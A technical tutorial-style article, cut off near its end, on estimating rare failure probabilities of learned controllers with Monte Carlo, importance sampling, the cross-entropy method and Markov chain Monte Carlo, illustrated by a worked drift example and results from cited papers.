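# Estimating Failure Probabilities of Learned Controllers with Markov Chain Monte Carlo and Importance Sampling

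## Failure probability and the cost of plain simulation

A learned controller is a program that steers a machine and whose behaviour comes from training, not from rules written by an engineer. Most are neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of numerical weights that training adjusts. Failure probability estimation means working out how often such a controller fails in ordinary operation. Engineers do this mostly in simulation, because failures of real cars, aircraft and robots are dangerous and expensive. The simplest method is to run the simulator many times and count the failures. A good controller fails so rarely that this can take millions of runs or more, and researchers have therefore turned to two families of statistical methods. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for this change. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses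 a random walk to explore failures.

### The quantities involved

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, worked with a typical learned controller, a small neural network that makes a four-legged Go2 robot walk in simulation. The network has about 190,000 weights, takes 48 numbers describing the robot's state, and returns corrections to the targets of 12 joints. The terrain varies from step to step. Before the paper's proposed improvements, the robot fails in about one of every 2,800 runs (a rate of 3.58 × 10⁻⁴).

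The network and the simulated robot together form the *system under test*, a single program that takes random inputs and either fails or does not. A *disturbance* x_t is a random input at time step t. For the Go2 it is the terrain; for other systems it may be a gust of wind, sensor noise or another driver's braking. A *trajectory* τ is one complete simulated run of T steps. The starting state s₁ and the disturbances x₁ to x_T determine the trajectory, provided that any randomness inside the controller also counts as a disturbance.

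The *nominal distribution* p gives the probability of each trajectory in ordinary operation. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let each disturbance depend on the state s_t that the system has reached. With all randomness moved into the starting state and the disturbances, the density of a trajectory is then

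p(τ) = p(s₁) · p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T).

Engineers choose these factors from recorded data or expert judgement.

A *failure score* f(τ) assigns each trajectory τ a number that is higher the closer the run came to failure. For collisions, a common choice is the negative of the smallest distance between the two vehicles. The run fails when the score reaches a *threshold* γ. Counting failures requires only knowing whether each run failed, but many faster methods use the score to distinguish near misses from runs that were never in danger.

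The *failure probability* μ is the probability that a trajectory drawn from p fails:

μ = P(f(τ) ≥ γ) = ∫ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} p(τ) dτ.

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 for a failing trajectory and 0 for a safe one, so the integral is the total nominal probability of all failing trajectories. The value of μ depends on p as much as on the controller, so an error in p directly causes an error in μ.

### A running example

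For most systems nobody can compute this integral. One exception is a vehicle that should hold a straight line for 25 time steps while random pushes move it sideways. Each push is an independent standard normal variable, the pushes add up, and nothing corrects them. The failure score is the total drift x₁ + … + x₂₅, and the run fails when the drift is at least 20. A sum of 25 independent standard normal variables is itself normal, with variance 25 and standard deviation 5. The threshold therefore lies four standard deviations from the mean, and

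μ = 1 − Φ(4) ≈ 3.17 × 10⁻⁵,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. That is about one failure in 31,600 runs.

A failure can come from a long series of moderate pushes in the same direction, which is rare even though no single push is extreme. In the most likely failing trajectory, all 25 pushes equal 0.8, a value that a standard normal variable exceeds about one time in five. *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) uses a test problem of the same form, in which an aircraft drifts in altitude. With five steps and a limit of 15 standard deviations of a single push, the failure probability drops to about 9.85 × 10⁻¹², so plain simulation would need about 100 billion runs on average to produce one failure.

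### Falsification, verification and estimation

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes estimating μ from *falsification*, the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. An engineer can replay a falsifying sequence to look for the cause, but it gives almost no information about how often the system fails. In the drift example, falsification is trivial because 25 pushes of 0.8 cause a failure. If the threshold rises from 20 to 30, falsification stays just as easy (25 pushes of 1.2), while μ falls from 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁹.

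*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that in many domains, as in the drift example, some failure can almost always be reached, so its method looks for the most likely failure instead of any failure. Even the most likely failing trajectory does not determine μ, because μ sums over all failing trajectories and there may be many or few others nearby. If a search finds no failure, the engineer cannot tell whether the system is safe or the search was poor.

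*Formal verification* tries to prove mathematically that no trajectory in a stated set fails. Within that set, a proof gives a stronger guarantee than sampling can. But the engineer needs full access to the system and a description of it in a formal language, which realistic simulators seldom have. Neural networks add to the difficulty, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes verifying them as an open problem after years of annual contests between tools. A contest problem consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. A proof about a controller in operation must also follow the network and the system it controls through every time step.

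A proof also guarantees nothing outside the set of conditions it covers. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) tests a neural network that other researchers had formally verified on MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The proof guaranteed a reward above 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.4, with the car at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01. In 50 million plain simulations, the controller missed the required reward with a frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. The proof was still correct, but it covered practically none of these runs, because a starting velocity of exactly zero has probability zero under the new distribution.

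If a system can fail, verification can only show that failures exist. We already know this about a car in city traffic, so it is more useful to estimate how often failures happen. Estimation cannot prove that failures are absent, and the failure probability μ does not by itself identify what went wrong.

### The error of plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo draws N independent trajectories from p and takes the fraction that fail as its estimate, written μ̂. Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability μ. The indicator of failure has mean μ. Its square equals itself, so its variance is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). The average of N independent indicators has the same mean, which makes the estimate unbiased, and a variance of μ(1 − μ)/N. The *relative error* is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value:

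relative error = √(μ(1 − μ)/N) / μ = √((1 − μ)/(μN)).

When μ is small, 1 − μ is practically 1, so the relative error is about one over the square root of μN, the expected number of failures. An error of 10% takes about 100 failures and an error of 1% takes about 10,000, whatever the system. The formula does not include the number of disturbances, so plain Monte Carlo works as well with a thousand of them as with one. Its weakness is that the number of runs needed for a fixed relative error grows as 1/μ, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) also notes.

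For the Go2 robot, 100 failures take about 280,000 runs. For the drift example, solving the formula for N at a relative error of 0.1 gives

N = (1 − μ)/(0.1² · μ) ≈ 100 / (3.17 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.16 million runs.

| Runs of the drift example | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 73% | 178% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 1 million | 32 | practically zero | 18% |
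| 3.16 million | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

At μ = 10⁻⁹, the same precision takes 100 billion runs. Probabilities that low still matter for widely used systems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that more than a billion people might run at once, where a one-in-a-billion failure would occur repeatedly.

Experiments agree with the formula. Delecki and colleagues gave plain Monte Carlo 50,000 runs on each of four simulated systems and repeated every experiment ten times. On an inverted pendulum with μ = 1.96 × 10⁻⁵, a batch of 50,000 runs contains 0.98 failures on average, which implies a relative error of 101%. The measured spread was 99%. Roughly three batches in eight should contain no failures and give an estimate of zero. On the other three systems, the estimates differed from the reference value by 28% to 74% on average. The reference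 values are also plain Monte Carlo estimates, from ten million runs each, and the pendulum's has a relative error of about 7%.

### When no run fails

An estimate of zero is not evidence that μ is zero. If the failure probability is μ, then N runs in a row stay clean with probability (1 − μ)^N. Values of μ for which this is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, and ruling them out gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

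(1 − μ)^N = 0.05, so μ = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N.

A thousand clean runs thus support only the claim that μ is below about 0.3%. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, generalize the bound to k observed failures. It is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability of at least 5%. In the drift example, 10,000 runs will most likely produce no failures, which gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, nearly ten times the true value.

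The same arithmetic determines how many runs it takes to see one failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to keep a simulated humanoid standing and counted a run as a failure when the head sank below a fixed height. The median controller of the five they tested fell once in 110,000 runs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one fall requires more than 300,000 runs, more than were used in all of training. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 510,000 runs.

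Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 controllers saved at different points in training. Under plain simulation, 36 of them never failed during the evaluation. All 36 therefore had an estimated failure probability of zero, and the experimenter could only choose among them at random.

### What changes when the controller is learned

The formulas above hold for any program, but the drift example was simple enough to solve with algebra, without simulation. A neural network is not. Even if its weights are fully known, its output at one step changes the state it receives at the next, and after a few dozen steps nobody can write the set of failing trajectories in a form that can be integrated. Corso and colleagues call a system a *black box* if its model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, many neural networks are black boxes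 even to the people who trained them, and the tester can only feed in disturbances and record scores.

The set of failing trajectories can also have a complicated shape. In the drift example, it is everything on one side of a flat boundary. But for the verified MountainCar network, Sinha and colleagues found a failure region with extremely irregular, sharply curved geometry, even though the space of starting conditions has only two dimensions. The experiment does not show how much of that shape comes from the network and how much from the car's own dynamics. There may also be several separate regions, each called a *failure mode*, and a method that finds one but misses another will underestimate μ.

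Average performance is a poor guide to how often a controller fails or in how many ways. Sinha and colleagues compared two neural-network drivers on a simulated race track whose average rewards were almost equal, 903 and 899. Their probabilities of a disastrous reward of 150 or less were about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the driver that failed more often did so in two distinct ways rather than one. Each run took up to a minute, so they stopped at two million plain runs. That many runs would yield about 50 failures for one driver and 19 for the other, giving relative errors of 14% and 23% in the estimated failure probabilities.

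Engineers often save runs by steering tests toward suspected weaknesses, but this does not help with failures nobody foresaw. Lipkis and Agogino of NASA give the example of a hovering drone whose controller corrects only the larger of its two horizontal offsets. The controller should switch off near the centre, but a sign error makes it switch off wherever the two offsets are nearly equal in size. This opens narrow corridors along the diagonals through which the drone can drift out of bounds. A plain simulation of ten million runs produced no failure. An engineer can find such an error by reading the code, but a neural network's weights contain no comparable line to inspect. Each round of retraining also produces a new controller with a new μ, so failure-free runs of the old one no longer count toward the 3/N bound.

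The drone controller is hand-written, and so are many of the controllers used to test methods in this literature. The pendulum of Delecki and colleagues follows fixed rules, their car at a pedestrian crossing uses a standard car-following formula, and their F-16 uses a conventional ground-avoidance routine. The simulated rocket landings of Sinha and colleagues use an industry-standard control law. All of these papers treat the controller as a black box or nearly so, and the mathematics of the estimate is the same whether or not the controller contains a neural network. A method's accuracy may not transfer to neural networks so easily. On MountainCar, two of the three more elaborate methods that Sinha and colleagues tried did worse than plain Monte Carlo with the same number of simulator calls, while on the rockets all three did much better.

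## Importance sampling and the distribution of failures

Importance sampling produces extra failures and corrects for them by giving each one a weight. In the drift example, a good sampling distribution reduces the number of runs needed for a 10% relative error from 3.16 million to about 450. A bad sampling distribution can make the estimate worse than one from plain Monte Carlo, sometimes with no visible sign of a problem.

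### The estimator and its variance

The distribution that supplies the runs is the *proposal* q. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral for μ leaves its value unchanged:

μ = ∫ 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} · [p(τ)/q(τ)] · q(τ) dτ.

The ratio w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ) is the *importance weight*. The integral is now an average over trajectories from q, so the engineer draws N of them and computes

μ̂ = (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ}.

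A failure that is a thousand times as likely under q as under p counts as a thousandth of a failure. Each term in the sum has mean μ, so the estimate is unbiased for any N.

This requires q to be positive on every failing trajectory that p can produce, though q may be zero on safe ones. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) includes this condition in its definition of the estimator. A proposal that violates the condition can still look very successful. Suppose we draw each push in the drift example uniformly between 0.8 and 1.8. Every run then fails, because 25 pushes of at least 0.8 add up to at least 20. But nearly all failures under the nominal distribution contain some pushes outside that range, so the estimate converges to about 10⁻¹⁹ instead of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵.

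The variance of a single term is its mean square minus μ². One of the two factors of w in the mean square turns the average over q back into an average over p:

E_q[w² · 1{f ≥ γ}] = ∫ 1{f ≥ γ} · w · p dτ = E_p[w · 1{f ≥ γ}],

Var(μ̂) = (E_p[w · 1{f ≥ γ}] − μ²) / N.

The variance is large when failures that are fairly likely in ordinary operation are rare under q, because those failures have large weights. The weights of safe runs do not affect the variance.

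### Choosing the push in the drift example

The most likely failure in the drift example has 25 pushes of 0.8, so a natural proposal keeps each push normal with standard deviation 1 and moves its mean from 0 to some value a. A run with total drift S then has the weight exp(−aS + 25a²/2), and the variance of one term, divided by μ², is

relative variance = exp(25a²) · (1 − Φ(4 + 5a)) / μ² − 1.

For a = 0.8 this comes to 4.5. Dividing by the squared target error of 0.01 gives about 450 runs.

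| Mean push a | Runs that fail | Relative variance per run | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 31,600 | 3.16 million |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 53 | 5,300 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 4.5 | 450 |
| 1.2 | 98% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 1.6 | 99.997% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |

Making failures as common as possible is the wrong aim. With a mean push of 1.6, practically every run fails, but the typical run drifts by 40, far past the threshold, and has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴. About 83% of μ comes from failures with a drift between 20 and 22. A batch of 1,000 runs has an 88% chance of containing none of these. The estimate is then far too low, but it can seem reliable to the engineer because it looks stable and is based on about a thousand failures.

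### The proposal with zero variance

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution itself, the nominal distribution restricted to failing trajectories and rescaled:

q*(τ) = p(τ) · 1{f(τ) ≥ γ} / μ.

Every trajectory from q* fails and has the weight p/q* = μ, so each term in the estimate is exactly μ, the variance is zero, and a single run is enough. In the drift example, q* produces drifts with a mean of 21.1 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The proposal with a mean push of 0.8 produces drifts around 20 with a standard deviation of 5, so half of its runs are safe and the failing ones overshoot by very different amounts.

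Importance sampling cannot use q* directly, because the density of q* contains μ, the unknown probability being estimated. A Markov chain can draw trajectories from q* without the value of μ, but computing the importance weights still requires the density. Importance sampling therefore needs a proposal that resembles q* and has a computable density.

A common measure of the resemblance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from q* to q, the average over failing trajectories of the logarithm of q*/q:

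D(q*‖q) = E_{q*}[log(q*(τ)/q(τ))].

The divergence D is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q gives less density to likely failures. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that an accurate estimate takes roughly exp(D) runs. For plain Monte Carlo in the drift example, D is log(1/μ) = 10.4, and exp(D) is 31,600, the average number of runs per failure. For a mean push of 0.8, D is about 1.5 and exp(D) about 4. These figures only indicate a scale, since Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only with more than 6 × 10¹² times exp(D) runs.

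Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the rough rule with an exact condition. They show that over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, with μ shrinking or the number of disturbances growing, μ̂/μ converges to 1 exactly when w(τ)/(Nμ) tends to zero for a trajectory τ drawn from the failure distribution. The weights of all failures in a batch should add up to about Nμ, so this condition means that no typical failure may account for a noticeable share of the total.

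### Weights over many time steps

For a trajectory, p and q are both products over time steps. If the proposal changes only the disturbances, the starting-state density cancels, and the weight is

w(τ) = [p(x₁ | s₁)/q(x₁ | s₁)] · … · [p(x_T | s_T)/q(x_T | s_T)].

A small mismatch in each factor compounds. Suppose that the simulation includes a standard normal disturbance with no bearing on failure, and the proposal needlessly shifts its mean by δ. The factor for one step is exp(−δx + δ²/2), and its mean square under q is

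E_q[w_t²] = E_p[w_t] = exp(δ²/2) · E_p[exp(−δx)] = exp(δ²).

The needless shift multiplies the second moment of the estimate by exp(Tδ²) over T steps. With δ = 0.3, this is an increase of 9% for one step, but a factor of exp(18), or about 7 × 10⁷, for 200 steps. Sampling an irrelevant disturbance with the right mean but too much spread has a similar effect. A standard deviation 20% too large at each of 200 steps multiplies the second moment by about 18,000, according to a formula in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo methods*.

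A long horizon does not by itself increase the relative variance. If the drift example had 2,500 steps and a threshold still four standard deviations out, the right mean push would be 0.08 per step, and the relative variance would again be 4.5. The variance grows when the proposal changes disturbances in ways that do not bring the system closer to failure, and a long simulation with many random inputs has more disturbances that can be changed this way.

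The *effective sample size* summarises how unevenly the weight falls on the runs:

N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals N when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single run dominates. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random duration. The project takes 18 days on average, and the aim is to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70. Owen first quadrupled the mean duration of every task. With 10,000 runs, the effective sample size was 4.9, and one run had 43% of the total weight. Owen then quadrupled the mean durations of only the four tasks on the critical path, those whose delays hold up the whole project. With 200,000 runs, the effective sample size was about 7,470. The estimate was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of about 1%, and its variance was roughly 1,200 times smaller than that of plain Monte Carlo.

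For a failure probability, it makes sense to include only the failing runs in N_eff. In the drift example with a mean push of 0.8, the failing runs among 450 have an effective sample size of about 82, which matches the 10% error. Over all runs, the second moment of the weights is exp(16), nearly nine million, because safe runs with little drift are common under p and rare under q. An engineer who computed N_eff over all runs would therefore reject a very good proposal. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, gives a one-dimensional example of how a proposal can be good for one estimate and much worse for another. Moving a standard normal variable's mean to 2.326 reduces the variance of the estimated probability of exceeding 2.326 by a factor of 37, but increases the variance of the variable's estimated mean by a factor of 1,433.

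### The cross-entropy method

In the drift example, algebra gives the right push. For a neural-network controller, the engineer has to learn the proposal from simulations. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, starts from a family of proposals q_θ, such as normal distributions with adjustable means, and looks for the parameters θ that minimise D(q*‖q_θ). Only the part of the divergence with log q_θ depends on θ, so this is the same as maximising the average of log q_θ over failing trajectories. The constant 1/μ drops out, which removes the obstacle that made q* unusable. If the runs come from a current proposal q_k, the quantity to maximise is

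(1/N) · Σ 1{f(τᵢ) ≥ γ} · [p(τᵢ)/q_k(τᵢ)] · log q_θ(τᵢ).

When the disturbances have normal distributions with adjustable means, each new mean is the weighted average of its disturbance over the failing runs. De Boer and colleagues also discuss minimising the variance itself, which usually requires numerical optimisation instead of a closed formula.

The update has nothing to learn from if no run fails. The weighted average becomes 0/0, as Owen points out, and with μ near 10⁻⁵ this is what a first batch of a thousand nominal runs will almost always give. The method therefore starts with an easier threshold and raises it:

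1. Set the first proposal equal to the nominal distribution.
2. Draw N trajectories from the current proposal and compute their failure scores.
3. Set a temporary threshold that only the top share ρ of the runs reach. If this is above γ, use γ.
4. Fit the new proposal to the runs that reach the temporary threshold, weighting each by p/q_k.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the temporary threshold equals γ.
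6. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the importance sampling estimate.

Corso and colleagues report values of ρ between 0.01 and 0.2 in studies of cars and aircraft collision avoidance. With ρ = 0.1 and large batches, the drift example takes three rounds. The temporary thresholds are 6.4, 15.2 and 20, and the mean push rises to 0.35, then 0.66, then 0.845. The average push in a failing trajectory is also 0.845, and sampling with it again gives a relative variance of 4.5.

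De Boer and colleagues applied the method to a small network of five roads with random lengths to estimate the probability that the shortest route is longer than 2. Five rounds of 1,000 runs and a final batch of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 3%. Plain Monte Carlo needed 100 million runs to reach the same precision and gave 1.30 × 10⁻⁵. The method raised the mean length of the first road from 0.25 to 1.69 but raised that of the middle connecting road only from 0.10 to 0.13, so it avoided most of the needless shift that ruined Owen's first attempt.

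The method relies on near misses resembling failures. If the highest-scoring runs lead away from the failures that matter, raising the threshold shifts the proposal distribution in the wrong direction.

### Forward and reverse divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric. The cross-entropy method minimises the *forward* divergence D(q*‖q), which averages log(q*/q) over failures. The *reverse* divergence D(q‖q*) averages log(q/q*) over trajectories from the proposal. It is infinite if q can produce safe trajectories, because q* is zero for them. Every normal proposal in the drift example therefore has an infinite reverse divergence, including the one that needs only 450 runs.

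An engineer could keep the reverse divergence finite by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth one, but it could still be small for a proposal that misses many failures. Suppose that the vehicle fails when it drifts by 20 to either side, and a proposal reproduces exactly the failures on the right. Its reverse divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, although the estimate will be half the true value. The forward divergence is infinite because the proposal gives no density to half of the failures. Delecki and colleagues use the forward divergence for this reason.

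Minimizing the forward divergence helps only if the family contains a good proposal. In the two-sided problem, the failing pushes average to zero, so if only the mean of each push can be adjusted, the best member of the family is the nominal distribution. In practice, a chance imbalance in an early batch can shift the proposal to one side, where it stays. Owen ran the method on two independent standard normal variables, with failure when the larger exceeds 6. The proposal shifted toward large values of one variable, and the estimate was about half the true probability.

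### When the fitted proposal is too narrow

If the engineer uses a richer family and also fits the variances and correlations of the 25 pushes, the proposal can match the mean and standard deviation of the failing drifts, 21.1 and 1.1. The forward divergence drops from 1.4 to 0.4, but the variance of the estimate becomes infinite. A normal density with standard deviation 1.1 falls off much faster than the nominal drift's density, which has standard deviation 5, so the weights grow without limit for large drifts. A batch of a thousand runs would still usually come within a few percent of μ, since runs with enormous weights almost never occur. But the usual standard error formula no longer applies, because it assumes a finite variance.

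Beh and colleagues analyse normal distributions with a flat failure boundary, as in the drift example, and find a similar trade-off. The optimal proposal needs far fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo to converge, but their calculation of moments suggests that plain Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to work.

Fitting becomes harder as the number of disturbances grows. Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, report that the cross-entropy method with normal proposals typically works well up to about ten dimensions and then deteriorates quickly. The limiting factor is estimating the covariance matrix, the table of variances and correlations, which has 325 distinct entries for 25 pushes. For failure events that do not become rarer as the dimension d grows, they prove that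 an accurate fit requires N/d to grow faster than the largest weight. A proposal that is very narrow in some direction tends to increase the largest weight, so it also makes the next fit less reliable.

*An Efficient Algorithm for Rare-event Probability Estimation, Combinatorial Optimization, and Counting* (Botev and Kroese, 2008) compares methods on a road network with 150 random lengths, using about 2.8 million runs for each method. The cross-entropy estimate averaged 2 × 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 106%, while a method without weights gave 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ with a relative error of 2%. Screening, which leaves unimportant variables at their nominal distribution, raised the cross-entropy estimate to 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ and reduced its relative error to 33%.

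Several recent methods try to keep the proposal from collapsing. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) sets a lower limit on the proposal's variances. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adds distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme values more often, but notes that the benefit fades in high dimension.

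### The defensive mixture

Hesterberg's remedy is simpler. A *defensive mixture* draws a share λ of the runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from the fitted proposal q₀:

q(τ) = λ · p(τ) + (1 − λ) · q₀(τ).

Since q is never smaller than λp, no weight can exceed 1/λ. The proposal also covers every possible failure, however badly q₀ fits. Putting the bound into the variance formula gives

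Var(μ̂) ≤ (μ/λ − μ²) / N,

so for a rare failure the mixture needs at most about 1/λ times as many runs as plain Monte Carlo. Hesterberg generally uses λ between 0.1 and 0.5. If q₀ is good, the insurance is cheap. With λ = 0.1 and a mean push of 0.8, the drift example takes about 510 runs instead of 450.

The weight of every run must use the density of the whole mixture, whichever component the run came from. The simulator must also choose between p and q₀ only once per run. If it chose at every time step, the bound on the weight would be 1/λ for each step and (1/λ)^T for a run of T steps, which is 10²⁰⁰ for λ = 0.1 and T = 200.

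A mixture can also contain a separate proposal for each known way of failing. Hesterberg estimated the probability, about 0.003, that an electric utility would run out of oil during a three-month winter. With half of the runs drawn from the nominal distribution and half from a single fitted proposal, the method was about 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo. Replacing that proposal with seven, one for each combination of months in which a shortage could build up, raised this to 55 times.

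Designing those seven proposals required knowing how shortages arise. If a learned controller has an unknown failure mode, samples from the nominal share of a defensive mixture will hit it only at the rate of plain Monte Carlo. With a nominal share of λ = 0.1 and an unknown mode of probability 10⁻⁵, the first hit takes a million runs on average.

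## Sampling failures with a Markov chain

A *Markov chain*, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before it, can draw from the failure distribution q* even though μ is unknown. Here, each state is a whole trajectory. The engineer takes a run that fails, changes its disturbances, simulates it again, and either keeps the new version or returns to the old one. If the rule for this choice is right, the chain eventually produces different failures in the proportions they would have in operation. It can be very hard to tell whether the chain has run long enough.

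### The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm

The usual rule comes from physics. Geyer, in *Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, traces it to Los Alamos, where Metropolis and colleagues simulated a liquid in equilibrium with its gas in 1953, and to Hastings, who generalised the method in 1970. For the failure distribution, it works as follows:

1. Start from a trajectory τ that fails.
2. Draw a candidate τ′ from a move distribution g(τ′ | τ), for example by adding a little noise to every disturbance.
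3. Simulate the candidate. If it is safe, reject it.
4. If it fails, compute r = [p(τ′) · g(τ | τ′)] / [p(τ) · g(τ′ | τ)] and accept the candidate with probability min(1, r).
5. After an acceptance, the next state is τ′. After a rejection, it is τ again, and τ counts once more in the sample.
6. Repeat from step 2.

The rule compares the density of q* at two failing trajectories, and μ cancels:

q*(τ′)/q*(τ) = [p(τ′)/μ] / [p(τ)/μ] = p(τ′)/p(τ).

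To see why the rule works, suppose that the move is symmetric, so that g(τ′ | τ) = g(τ | τ′), and that the current trajectory already has the distribution q*. The chain then goes from τ to τ′ with density

q*(τ) · g(τ′ | τ) · min(1, q*(τ′)/q*(τ)) = g(τ′ | τ) · min(q*(τ), q*(τ′)).

Swapping τ and τ′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. So if the current trajectory has distribution q*, the chain is as likely to be at τ and move to τ′ as it is to be at τ′ and move to τ. The next trajectory therefore also has distribution q*. A distribution that a step of the chain leaves unchanged is called *stationary*. When the proposed moves are asymmetric, the two g factors in step 4 keep these probabilities equal.

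In the drift example, we can propose a candidate by adding independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each of the 25 pushes. If the candidate's drift is at least 20, the chain accepts it with probability min(1, exp((Σx² − Σx′²)/2)), which is 61% when the candidate's sum of squares is larger by 1. When the disturbances do not depend on the state, the engineer can compute p(τ′) and make this random choice before running the simulator, which saves a simulation whenever the candidate is rejected at this step.

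### Choosing the move

Adding noise to the current trajectory is a *random-walk* move. It only requires knowing p and whether each candidate fails, so it works for a black box. The step size is hard to choose. In the drift example, a chain with σ = 0.05 accepts about 81% of candidates but moves so little that, by a rough calculation, a single push needs about 1,000 steps to become nearly independent of its starting value. With σ = 0.2, the chain accepts about 42% and needs about 120 steps. Lipkis and Agogino suggest the nominal distribution as a natural source of noise, which here means σ = 1. The chain then accepts only about 1% of candidates, because noise of that size in 25 directions nearly always leads to a much less likely trajectory. *Geometry and Dynamics for Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that this problem is general, because in high dimensions probability concentrates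 in a small part of the space and a random walk does not adapt to the shape of that part.

An *independence* move draws a candidate trajectory from a fixed proposal q, regardless of the current trajectory. It needs the density of q but no derivatives. Here r becomes the ratio of the two trajectories' importance weights, so a proposal that is good for importance sampling is also good for this move. With a mean push of 0.8, the chain accepts about 17% of candidates in the drift example. If q is the nominal distribution, the chain accepts exactly those candidates that fail, on average one every 31,600 steps. A poorly matched q can also make the chain stick at trajectories with large weights. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) gives an example in which the estimate from such a chain was still far off after 300,000 steps.

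Gradient-based moves use the slope of the log density to choose a direction. If π is the density to be sampled and x the list of disturbances, a *Langevin* move proposes

x′ = x + h · ∇log π(x) + √(2h) · η,

where h sets the step size and η is standard normal noise. The Metropolis–Hastings rule then corrects for the asymmetry of the move. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* treats x as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is −log π(x). It gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for many small steps, and proposes the place where it ends up. One such move can carry the chain a long way and still have a high chance of acceptance, although each small step costs a simulation and a gradient.

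The gradient of log p is usually easy to compute, but in the drift example, following it shrinks every push toward zero and so leads toward safety. To steer Langevin or Hamiltonian moves toward failure, the engineer also needs the gradient of the failure score. Computing that gradient requires a *differentiable simulator*, which lets software calculate how the outcome changes with each disturbance.

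### The flat region of safe trajectories

Every safe trajectory has density zero under q*. A chain cannot start in this region, because the denominator of r would be zero. A gradient would not help either, because the density is flat throughout the region and jumps at its edge.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, replace the sharp failure indicator with a smooth penalty. If Δ(τ) is the distance by which a run misses failure, and zero for a run that fails, their target density is

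π(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(−Δ(τ)²/(2ε)).

Safe trajectories now have a small positive density that rises toward the failure boundary, so the chain can start from a safe run and the gradient points toward failure. However, some samples will be safe. In the drift example, about 90% of samples would be failures for ε = 0.01 and 71% for ε = 0.1, the two ends of the range that worked well for Delecki and colleagues. The penalty factor is constant over the failing trajectories, so once the engineer discards the safe samples, the rest follow q* exactly. A smaller ε produces fewer safe samples but makes the slope at the boundary steeper, so a gradient-based chain must take smaller steps.

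### Long-run behaviour and actual behaviour

The Metropolis–Hastings rule makes q* a stationary distribution of the chain. If the chain can also get from any failing trajectory to any other, its distribution approaches q* in the long run, but these two properties don't guarantee that it will be close to q* after a million steps.

An unusual starting trajectory biases the early part of a run, so many users discard that part as *burn-in*. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, recommend starting by discarding about the first half of each chain, partly because the sampler can tune its step size during that time. Geyer considers burn-in unnecessary if the chain starts at a point one would not mind having in the sample. The starting point matters less in a long run because the bias it causes shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random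 error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

Successive states also resemble one another. The *autocorrelation* ρ_k is the correlation between values k steps apart, and a chain's effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + 2ρ₃ + …).

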